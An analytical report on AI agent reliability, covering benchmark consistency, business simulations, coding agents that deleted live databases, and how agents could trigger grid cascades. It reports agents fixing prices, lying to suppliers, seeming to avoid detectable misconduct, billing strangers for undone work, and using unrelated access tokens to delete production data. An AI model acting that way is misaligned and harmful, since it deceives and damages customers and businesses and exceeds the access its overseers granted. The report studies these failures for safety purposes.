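Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, and the four most accurate agents had the four highest scores, all above 0.8. Their accuracy partly explains this, because an agent that passes nearly every task can have few tasks with mixed results across runs. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 because it failed so consistently. Even a score of 0.85 over five runs means that between 16% and 23% of tasks had mixed results, which is a lot for an agent that issues refunds without supervision.

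The testing method may also have made newer models look less consistent. The team turned off random sampling where they could, but reasoning models do not offer that setting, so they ran those with the usual randomness. Newer models are more likely to be reasoning models, which could explain some of the lack of progress in consistency.

The tracker has no results for models newer than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Opus 4.7, which are well behind the best models of December 2026. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, provides some evidence on their successors. It ran each model three times on each of 21 coding tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of its 63 runs. It passed 20 tasks at least once, so three of its five failures came from the one task it never passed, and at most two tasks had mixed results. By the Princeton formula, its outcome consistency was between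 0.92 and 0.96. This is only weak evidence that the newest models are more consistent, because coding tasks with automatic checks are probably easier to do consistently than open-ended research. The newest models also still make mistakes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither model met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

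### Why the same agent succeeds and then fails

When an agent succeeds on some attempts at a task and fails on others, this suggests that it can do the task but sometimes goes astray. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) tried to separate this kind of failure from a lack of ability, using recorded runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times with everyday and professional software. Models failed all three attempts in 65% of the model–task pairs, succeeded in all three in 12.5%, and had mixed results in the other 22.5%. Because the model and the task are the same within each mixed pair, Lee attributed the difference between success and failure to chance.

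Three attempts allow only a rough sorting. A model with a one-in-ten chance of completing a task would still get mixed results 27% of the time, although few people would call it capable of that task.

For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. Lee then scored each run by its overlap with this "canonical" list. The overlap is the number of tools that appear in both the run and the list, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the list is search, read, write and send, and a run uses search, read, write and delete, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

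Successful runs overlapped more with the list than failed runs of the same model on the same task, by an average of 0.06. Lee estimates that a difference of this size goes with a chance of success 5 percentage points higher. The effect is modest, and in about 40% of the model-task pairs with both successful and failed runs, the successful runs overlapped no more than the failed ones.

Lee detected no gap in the first half of the runs, and it became statistically significant only about three quarters of the way through. Once an agent had used a tool that was not on the list, the chance that its next call would also be off the list rose by about 23 percentage points. Lee concluded that agents fail through gradual, self-reinforcing drift rather than a single early mistake.

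The causal claim assumes that the random draws behind each run are unrelated to whether that run was going to succeed. This is plausible but not enough, because the draws affect everything an agent does in a run, not just which tools it picks. Suppose an agent opens the wrong spreadsheet near the start. The tool for opening files is on the list, so the overlap score doesn't change. Much later the numbers don't add up, and the agent uses unusual tools to fix them. The unusual tools would then be a symptom of the failure, but the records would show the same pattern, with no gap early on and a growing one later.

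Lee acknowledges that something unobserved in a run could cause both the departure from the list and the failure, and proposes an experiment to test this. Researchers would copy a run at the three-quarter mark, steer one copy back toward the usual tools, and compare the results. Until someone does this, the study is good evidence that failing runs look different by their later stages, but not that the departures cause the failures.

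A monitor could be useful either way. Lee calculates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest overlap at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This projection uses the same data and assumes that restarted runs would follow the list as closely as successful ones do. A restart can't undo an email or payment the agent has already sent.

### Running a shop for a year

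Toolathlon tasks take about 20 rounds of tool use on average. Andon Labs, a startup, tests agents on much longer jobs by having them run businesses. In its original Vending-Bench (2025), a simulation of a vending machine business, models lost track of orders or spiraled into behavior unrelated to the business.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried the idea in Anthropic's office, where they put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small real shop and told it to make a profit (Willison, 2025, *Project Vend*). Anthropic later admitted that the first phase had not worked financially. For the second phase, it gave the agent a tool for setting reminders, a way to collect payment before ordering, and another AI agent as its manager.

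Those early breakdowns have stopped, at least at this shop. Andon Labs' co-founder, Lukas Petersson, told Fortune (2026) that within six months the agent was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". After a year, he doubted that humans could do much better. But Petersson has a stake in the agent's success, and agents in his company's other businesses were still forgetting things in 2026.

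One of them, based on Google's Gemini, ran a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it competently arranged electricity, permits and job advertisements. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some days it ordered too much bread, or ordered too late to have any. A member of Andon Labs' staff blamed the agent's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When an old order dropped out of the window, the agent lost track of it.

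An agent managing a store in San Francisco had similar trouble. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy it had written itself. These lapses resemble the plant agent losing track of the rule about the valve, but with less at stake.

Andon Labs' current simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Epoch AI describes it as a test of reliability over many millions of tokens. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the leaderboard with an average final balance of $15,515 (± $1,074) over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182 (± $2,094). The model that earned more was also steadier here, although the balance also depends on skill at pricing and negotiation.

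Progress between versions has not been smooth. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model made mistakes the company associated with much weaker models. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also left its vending machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

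The company suspected that the model was thinking too much. At its "Max" reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at the lower "High" setting. The extra text filled its context window, so the system had to condense the agent's history more than twice as often, and details could be lost each time. The model did much better at "High", which supports the explanation without proving it. If the explanation is right, asking an agent to think harder could make it lose more details of its earlier work.

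Tests with real money have gone badly too. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven frontier models were each given $300 and a computer and told to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours they earned nothing. Meta's Muse chose to sleep for more than 40 hours in a row. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, and it then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices.

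The newest models behaved less dramatically in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026). According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses under rules that banned unsolicited messages. All 15 businesses lost money, between $18 and $503 each. Most human founders would also lose money in their first three days, so the losses are weak evidence about the models' steadiness.

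### Price-fixing in the business simulations

Qwen's invoices were a different kind of failure from forgotten bread orders. The 2026 results could mean that newer models steadily misbehave instead of breaking down, and the best evidence for this comes from Claude Fable 5.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing there. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It sent about six times as many messages to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of those messages about coordination was more than twice as high.

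With only 12 runs per model, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to form cartels. But nine runs out of 12 is a lot for any single kind of misconduct. If price-fixing counts as one repeated error, its error-incoherence is only 0.25, so the error is mostly bias.

Fable 5 was much less steady within a run. In one clear case of biased reasoning, it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

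The price-fixing is not clearly scheming, because the agent had been told to make money. The pressure to make money can also be strong. The reference page *Andon Labs* quotes an Arena prompt from tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. But Andon Labs also noticed that Fable 5, though willing to lie and collude, refused to commit insurance fraud even when testers tried to get it to. The company speculated that the model was avoiding whatever would be easiest to detect, and warned against reading too much into one evaluation. If the same pattern held up elsewhere, it would be more worrying than the price-fixing.

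Fable 5 often showed that it knew it was in a simulation, and it once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. It might therefore behave better in a real shop. But Qwen's invoices went to real people, so agents also misbehave outside simulations.

The idea of a trade also implies that misconduct should come with competence, and across models it doesn't:

| Model | Business results | Conduct |
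|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Beat Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in Vending-Bench 2 | Among the models that formed cartels and lied about refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | Beat Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the Arena | Never accepted an offer to fix prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fell for scams and left its machine empty | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| Claude Fable 5 | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena | Proposed price-fixing and lied to a supplier |

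GPT-5.5 did well without joining cartels, while Fable 5 formed them and still lost. Opus 4.8 had some of both problems. The later Opus 5 fits the idea better. It ranks second in Vending-Bench 2, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented competitors' quotes and coordinated prices after noting that this could be illegal. But it also broke 11 truces with its competitors, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Some recent models clearly have a recurring tendency toward misconduct, but in some cases it seems to have added to the older faults rather than replaced them.

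### Rare and severe errors

Benchmarks like these can show whether an agent handles ordinary work consistently and whether rewording a request is enough to make it fail. They are poorly suited to finding the single destructive act that could start a catastrophe. If an agent commits such an act in one of every 1,000 runs on average, a test of 130 runs (five attempts at each of 26 τ-bench tasks) would miss it 88% of the time. All 825 GAIA runs together would miss it 44% of the time. By comparison, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

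Averages can also hide a severe error that does turn up. The Princeton safety score multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, as does an agent that commits a high-severity violation (severity 1) in 1% of tasks. Since severity is capped at 1, a serious billing error and the deletion of every booking the airline holds could count the same. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere could not cancel out poor safety results.

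Even an agent with an outcome consistency of 1 could respond destructively to an input the test didn't include, and its copies would probably all respond the same way.

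## Coding agents that deleted live databases and cloud systems

Agents complete far more runs in everyday use than in any benchmark, so companies see destructive acts that a test would probably miss. But the evidence from these accidents is much weaker than a benchmark's, because each happened only once and most of the public details come from people with a reason to blame someone else.

### Kiro and the AWS cost tool

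In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, let the company's coding agent Kiro work on a live system. The Financial Times, citing four sources, reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours. The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, says the agent had operator-level permissions and didn't need a second person to approve its changes. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI fix an issue "without intervention" and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

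Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a normal way to repair a test system that nobody is using, but on a live system it leaves customers without the service until the rebuild is finished.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. According to The Decoder, the region is in mainland China.

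Amazon's statement disputed the cause and scale of the interruption but did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment or that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which fits the report that nobody had to review Kiro's changes.

The accounts conflict over a second outage, which the Financial Times linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder quotes it as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both of Amazon's statements could be true if the fault hit something outside AWS or something that only staff used, but too little is public to learn much from the incident.

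### The dispute over Amazon's retail outages

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document about the failures and a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out. An early version of the document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before managers were due to meet to discuss the document. The Financial Times saw both versions.

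Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

NDTV relays figures that Business Insider took from internal documents. On March 2, Amazon's assistant Q contributed to a fault that showed shoppers the wrong delivery times and led to about 120,000 lost orders. On March 5, another outage led to 6.3 million lost orders after someone changed the live system without formal approval. The report does not connect that change to AI. If the figures are right, the second outage led to more than 50 times as many lost orders as the fault involving Q.

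This supports Amazon's view that AI did not cause most of the damage. But Amazon went too far in saying that the cause of the one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI", since the engineer was following the tool's advice. Managers may have deleted the reference to protect a product, or an editor may have removed it because the evidence didn't support the claim.

Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. NDTV reports a 90-day "code safety reset" under which two people must review each change to about 335 critical systems. Both accounts could be true if the review rule covers all engineers, whether or not they use AI tools.

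### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described how it lost its live database, about 30 hours after the event. Railway, the company that hosted the database, gave its own account a little later in a post by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they support the following sequence:

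1. On Friday, April 24, 2026, the coding editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch.
2. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk, on Railway.
3. It looked for an access token, a string that works like a password for software, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.
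4. The agent sent a single delete command through Railway's programming interface, which carried it out immediately with no way to undo it. Someone deleting the same volume from Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.
5. The volume held the live database. By Crane's account, the database and its backups were gone in nine seconds.

Some press accounts got important details wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrote that the agent had used an AWS key, but Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a Railway token. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Crane treats them as separate companies, with Cursor supplying the editor and Anthropic the model inside it.

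The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When Crane wrote his post, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest of the data.

Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered the database and that PocketOS has all its data back. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also records a recovery. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer sets up backups. Crane had good reason to think the ordinary backups were lost, because the delete command had made them look unavailable.

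Crane and Abdelwahab still disagree about whether Railway let users limit what a token could do. Crane wrote that it didn't. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access.

### Later deletions in 2026

Similar accidents continued with newer models. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

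In September, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analyzing stock options, working only on copies and leaving the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent treated them as real folders while rebuilding the copy, followed them into the live files and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. The agent also wrecked the version history that the developer would have needed to restore them.

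In October, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season weeks before its release. The backup system had also failed, but the raw footage survived, so the producers could re-edit the season. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

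### How far each accident got

In all of these accidents, the agent or tool made an error, nothing effective blocked it, and it took effect before anyone could step in. These are the first three links of the pathway to catastrophe. The accidents differ in how far the damage spread and whether anyone could repair it.

| Accident | Why nothing blocked it | How far it spread | What limited the damage |
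|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro, December 2025 | A misconfigured role and no required review | One cost-tracking tool in one region | Little spread |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2 | An engineer trusted the tool's advice | Amazon's marketplaces worldwide | Recovery |
| PocketOS, April | A token with access to the whole account | Rental companies that used the software | Recovery, from offsite backups |
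| Stock-options files, September | The agent could delete live files | One developer's project | Little spread |

Kiro's accident stayed small because little depends on Cost Explorer. Two months earlier, in October, a bug in Amazon's ordinary automation software caused a 15-hour AWS outage that disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The two outages lasted about the same time, so the difference in harm came from which system failed. If an agent had made Kiro's mistake in a service that many others rely on, it could have caused harm closer to that of the October outage.

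The March 2 fault did spread, but Amazon mostly lost sales. The 120,000 lost orders would have had to average more than $8,000 each for the loss to reach $1 billion. Even the 6.3 million orders lost on March 5 would have had to average about $159 each. Lost sales are also not property damage, and many of the shoppers presumably came back later.

PocketOS recovered its data from a backup that Crane didn't know about and that the agent's token presumably couldn't reach. If Railway had kept every copy within reach of that token, the loss would have been permanent, though it would still have been a disaster only for one small company and its customers, far below the threshold for a catastrophe. These accidents are evidence that the early links can fail together, but they are weak evidence of how often the damage would spread through a power grid or a hospital.

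### The agent or the permission

Amazon argued that the involvement of AI tools in the Kiro outage was a coincidence, because "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but an AI agent did. Both points are true, but they don't settle much about the cause, because the deletion required the excessive permission as well as Kiro's decision to delete the environment.

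It is unclear whether human engineers with the same access and the same problem would have deleted the environment as often. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Checking that would require comparing the rates of destructive changes with and without agents on similar work. Amazon is not neutral, since it sells Kiro and had set a goal that 80% of its developers use AI tools every week. The newspaper's unnamed sources may not be neutral either, as Amazon's engineers reportedly resented being steered away from rival tools.

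Permissions are less to blame in the PocketOS case. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes the agent as "allowed to operate with production-level access", but by Crane's account nobody intended to give it that access. He says the agent searched for a token and used one that PocketOS had made for another purpose. If so, the agent shares the blame with whoever gave that token such broad access.

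This also means the first two links were not independent at PocketOS. The agent's readiness to fix the problem on its own led it both to choose the deletion and to find the access it needed.

Crane relied heavily on the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and admitted guessing that the deletion would affect only staging. The confession is weak evidence about the cause, because the model wrote it after Crane asked for an explanation, and a model given the rules and the record of the deletion could write a convincing apology whatever had gone wrong. One of the rules it quoted forbids destructive "git commands", which are version-control commands. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording may have influenced the agent less than Crane assumed.

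In other cases, human error contributed more. Claude Code deleted the live database of a course website run by engineer Alexey Grigorev after a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and admitted he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and execute the changes.

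Both the agent and its permissions can fairly be blamed, to different degrees in different cases. A company that wants to prevent another deletion is better off limiting the agent's access, because that works whatever the reason for the agent's decision. But predicting what agents will do when they run more important systems requires understanding why they decide to delete things.

### Why one accident cannot show what kind of error it was

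One deleted database is not enough to tell whether an agent would almost never do it again or would do it every time in the same situation. Suppose 10,000 teams give an agent a similar job and one loses its database. Each team may have had a one-in-10,000 chance of losing it. Or only one team may have left an access token with broad permissions where the agent would find it, and the agent would have used it on every attempt. In both cases, the public sees one angry post and hears nothing from the other 9,999 teams.

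The September deletion shows how misleading a run of successes can be. The agent did eleven repair jobs, and the first ten went well, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy full of junctions. If the agent regularly mistakes junctions for folders, it might have failed that job every time, not just occasionally.

The incidents also offer slight evidence of a consistent fault. At PocketOS, in July and in September, the agent apparently failed to tell a live system from a test one, and Grigorev's accident involved a similar confusion. Abdelwahab considers this a common weakness of agents. That may be right, but this confusion also makes a mistake much more likely to be reported, because an agent that wrecks an actual test system doesn't make the news.

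Collecting more incidents doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs were uneventful. Vendors' counts are at best leads. Nolan cites CodeRabbit's finding that AI-written code had about 1.7 times as many issues as human code, and Apiiro's finding that developers using AI introduced about ten times as many security issues. CodeRabbit sells code review and Apiiro is a security company, and both counted flaws in code rather than destructive acts by agents.

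Researchers could learn much more by rerunning the situation. They could build a copy of PocketOS's setup with a dummy database, put the same kind of token in the same unrelated file, and restart the same model 200 times from the moment it encountered the credential mismatch. If the model deleted the volume in 180 runs, the fault would be consistent, and every company with a similar setup would be exposed to it. If it deleted the volume in two runs, overwrote a configuration file in another and locked out a user in a fourth, it would look erratic. Two deletions and no other harm would be harder to classify, because a rare error can still be the same error each time. If the model never deleted anything, the true deletion rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

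Rerunning the agent from different points in the task would show where the danger arose. Suppose it deleted the volume in 1% of runs started from the beginning, 3% of those started from the credential mismatch, and 80% of those started after it had found the token. The risk would then depend mostly on whether it looked for a token and found one. Researchers could also label the volume "live customer data". If the deletions stopped, the agent had probably been mistaken about what it was deleting, whereas continued deletions would show that it was being reckless.

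Such a test needs the full record of the run, the exact model version and an accurate copy of the systems around it. Outsiders rarely have all three. Railway has already changed the interface that the PocketOS agent used, so researchers would have to recreate the old one. The agent might also notice that the database was a dummy and behave differently.

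## The 2003 blackout and AI agents in power grids

The deletions by coding agents did limited harm partly because little else depended on what the agents deleted. The parts of a power grid depend on each other much more. When a transmission line fails, its power shifts at once to other lines, which may then overload. On August 14, 2003, failures of this kind spread into a blackout across eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimated that the affected area had 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the total US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

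In the 2003 blackout, an ordinary software fault in one control room helped turn a few short circuits into a regional disaster. AI played no part, but AI agents could plausibly cause similar faults.

### From a stalled alarm program to a regional blackout

Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, stalled while processing an alarm. New data queued up behind it, and no more alarms reached the control room. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

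At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and a backup server took over automatically. The program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed too 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the staff restarted the main server, saw that every process was running, and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still not working.

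Meanwhile, between 15:05 and 15:42, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines short-circuited against trees that had grown too tall. None was overloaded, and the first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

AEP, a neighboring utility, called FirstEnergy at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check, but its own analysis software produced no results from 15:05 to 15:41.

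The task force concluded that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron. The company had no automatic system to do this, and its operators did not try to do it by hand. At 16:05:57 another major line, Sammis-Star, disconnected under overload, and after that nobody could have stopped the cascade.

Protective relays then spread the failure. A relay disconnects a line when its measurements suggest a short circuit. The most common kind divides the line's voltage V by its current I to get the apparent impedance:

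Z = V / I

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z, the ratio of voltage to current, falls. If Z stays below a set value for long enough, the relay opens the line. But a heavy overload on a weakened grid has the same effect. If the voltage drops by a fifth and the current doubles, Z falls to 40% of its normal value, and a relay set to act at 50% will disconnect a line that has no fault.

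Many important lines disconnected in this way, and each disconnection overloaded other lines. After 16:10:36 the failures came so fast that within nine seconds the northeast had split from the rest of the eastern grid. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

Relays also contained the blackout. Relays on long lines between Pennsylvania and New York opened early, without operator action, and cut off the failing region, and the grid to the south and west kept running. Most of New England kept its power because supply and demand there came back into balance.

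The blackout shows that a program can be dangerous without controlling anything. FirstEnergy's alarm program could not disconnect power lines, but its failure left operators with an outdated picture of the grid during most of the two hours in which they could have acted. The case is much weaker evidence that software faults usually lead to blackouts, because the same program had failed before without causing one. The 2003 blackout also required overgrown trees, the lack of an automatic way to cut demand, relay settings that nobody had coordinated across the region, and problems at the regional coordinator.

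It is also unclear whether the blackout met the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, because the threshold counts only property damage and the estimates cover all costs.

### How operators control a grid or a water plant

Engineers call the computers that run physical equipment operational technology, and usually describe it in layers. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describe where AI fits into these layers in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

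| Layer | Examples | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Circuit breakers, pumps, valves, sensors | They supply data for AI models |
| Local controllers | A small computer that starts a pump when a tank runs low | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| Control-room software | Screens, alarms and remote switching | Early warnings of equipment trouble |
| Site-wide systems | Operating records and maintenance schedules | Predicting repairs and recommending actions to operators |
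| Business networks | Office computers, planning and analysis | Language models and AI agents |

Protective devices and the physical limits of equipment work separately from the control room, so they hold whatever its software does. A relay acts on its own measurements, often within a fraction of a second, without a command. In a water plant, a float switch can stop a pump when the tank is full, and a chlorine pump can be too small to deliver a dangerous dose.

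Some of these safeguards are more secure than others. Someone with the right access can change a digital relay's settings remotely, but no command can change a physical limit such as the size of a pump. An agent that can operate equipment is therefore much more dangerous if it can also change the settings of the devices that protect that equipment.

### What AI does in utilities now

Most of the AI that utilities describe in public produces forecasts or advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, covers models that improve forecasts and recommend actions to operators in real time. According to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*, the grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy use AI to streamline parts of the process for connecting to the grid. This is planning work, so a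 mistake in it would not immediately disconnect a line.

Developers are also applying AI to alarms, the function that failed in 2003. The electricity research institute EPRI (2026) has built a tool that uses a language model to pick out critical alarms and answer operators' questions in plain English. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents another alarm tool, from a US national laboratory.

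California's grid operator, CAISO, which also coordinates reliability across much of the western United States, provides the clearest example of agents in daily use. Power plants and transmission companies send it more than 700 new requests a day to take equipment out of service. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that a group of agents now analyzes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Other agents answer questions about procedures and watch for emerging problems. Human reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and make the final decision.

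Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which built the system with CAISO, gives no error rate. The human check may also be weaker than it sounds. Reviewing the requests takes about 40 hours of staff time per day of outages, or roughly three and a half minutes for each new request. The agents save much time only if reviewers spend much less than that on each request, in which case the reviewers are relying on the agents to have caught the problems.

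At the same conference panel, a researcher from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that language models invent types of grid data and sometimes ignore instructions, for example by writing a database query in the wrong language. The laboratory also warned that feeding agents stale data could cause wrong answers and potentially cascading failures. A query in the wrong language will probably just fail, but a valid query that returns yesterday's list of working lines is more dangerous because the list looks correct.

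The trade publication Utility Dive reported in September 2026 that Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, intends to use agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously". The utility declined to say which processes, but said humans would remain responsible for managing risk. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is also funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

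None of these organizations reports letting a language-model agent disconnect lines or control power plants on its own. Narrower AI does have some direct control, through small models in local controllers that can balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. These models can't write a script or search a file system for a password, so they can't fail the way the agent at PocketOS did.

The public record is also incomplete. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered companies to list every use of AI in their operations because it was unclear how much they were using it. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why. If that is right, some utilities might struggle to tell after an accident whether an agent or an operator had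 made the error.

### What governments advise

CISA and its partners state that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also advise operators to:

- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop;
- send data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI lasting access to the network;
- set thresholds at which the system reverts to ordinary automation or manual control;
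- log the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines;
- test the AI away from live equipment before installing it.

All of this is voluntary, but it addresses the right problems. The agencies warn that AI in direct control can make a problem escalate before operators notice, and that linking actions more tightly raises the risk of cascading failure.

Letting data flow only out of the control network is probably the strongest of these measures, because an agent with no route into that network can't operate its equipment, whatever the reason for the agent's error. Requiring human approval offers less protection. FirstEnergy's operators had full authority over their grid in 2003 but lacked an accurate picture of it. An operator who relies on an agent's summary of the alarms when approving that agent's proposal could be in a similar position.

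### How an erratic agent could cause a blackout

Utilities normally run a grid so that it can lose any one major line or power plant without overloading the rest. One wrong command should therefore do little harm. To do serious harm, an agent would have to make several related mistakes, or make one when the grid was already weak.

Related mistakes are quite plausible, because a single false belief can produce many of them. Suppose a utility lets an agent switch lines to relieve overloads and also summarize alarms for the operators. On a hot afternoon, the following happens:

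1. A repair crew has taken line A out of service, but the note about it has dropped out of the agent's context window.
2. Line B starts to overload. The agent disconnects it, expecting line A to carry the power.
3. The power shifts to lines C and D, which overload. The agent treats this as a new problem and disconnects C.
4. The agent reports to the operators that it has relieved two overloads.
5. A relay disconnects line D, and neighboring lines begin to fail.

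In 2003, an hour passed between the loss of the first of the three lines and the loss of Sammis-Star, and FirstEnergy could have used that hour to cut demand. An agent with switching authority could use up the same safety margin in under a minute, before an operator had finished reading the first message.

The agent might also make things worse while trying to repair its mistake. Bengio and colleagues reported that, as of early 2026, leading AI systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in long tasks. A reliability engineer argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that companies will let agents fix faults by themselves, and that one day an agent's repairs will aggravate a fault it can't handle. People would then join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had done, perhaps while counteracting an agent that was still attempting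 repairs. The essay is about software services, where engineers can often restore an earlier version, but grid operators can't return the grid to its state ten minutes earlier.

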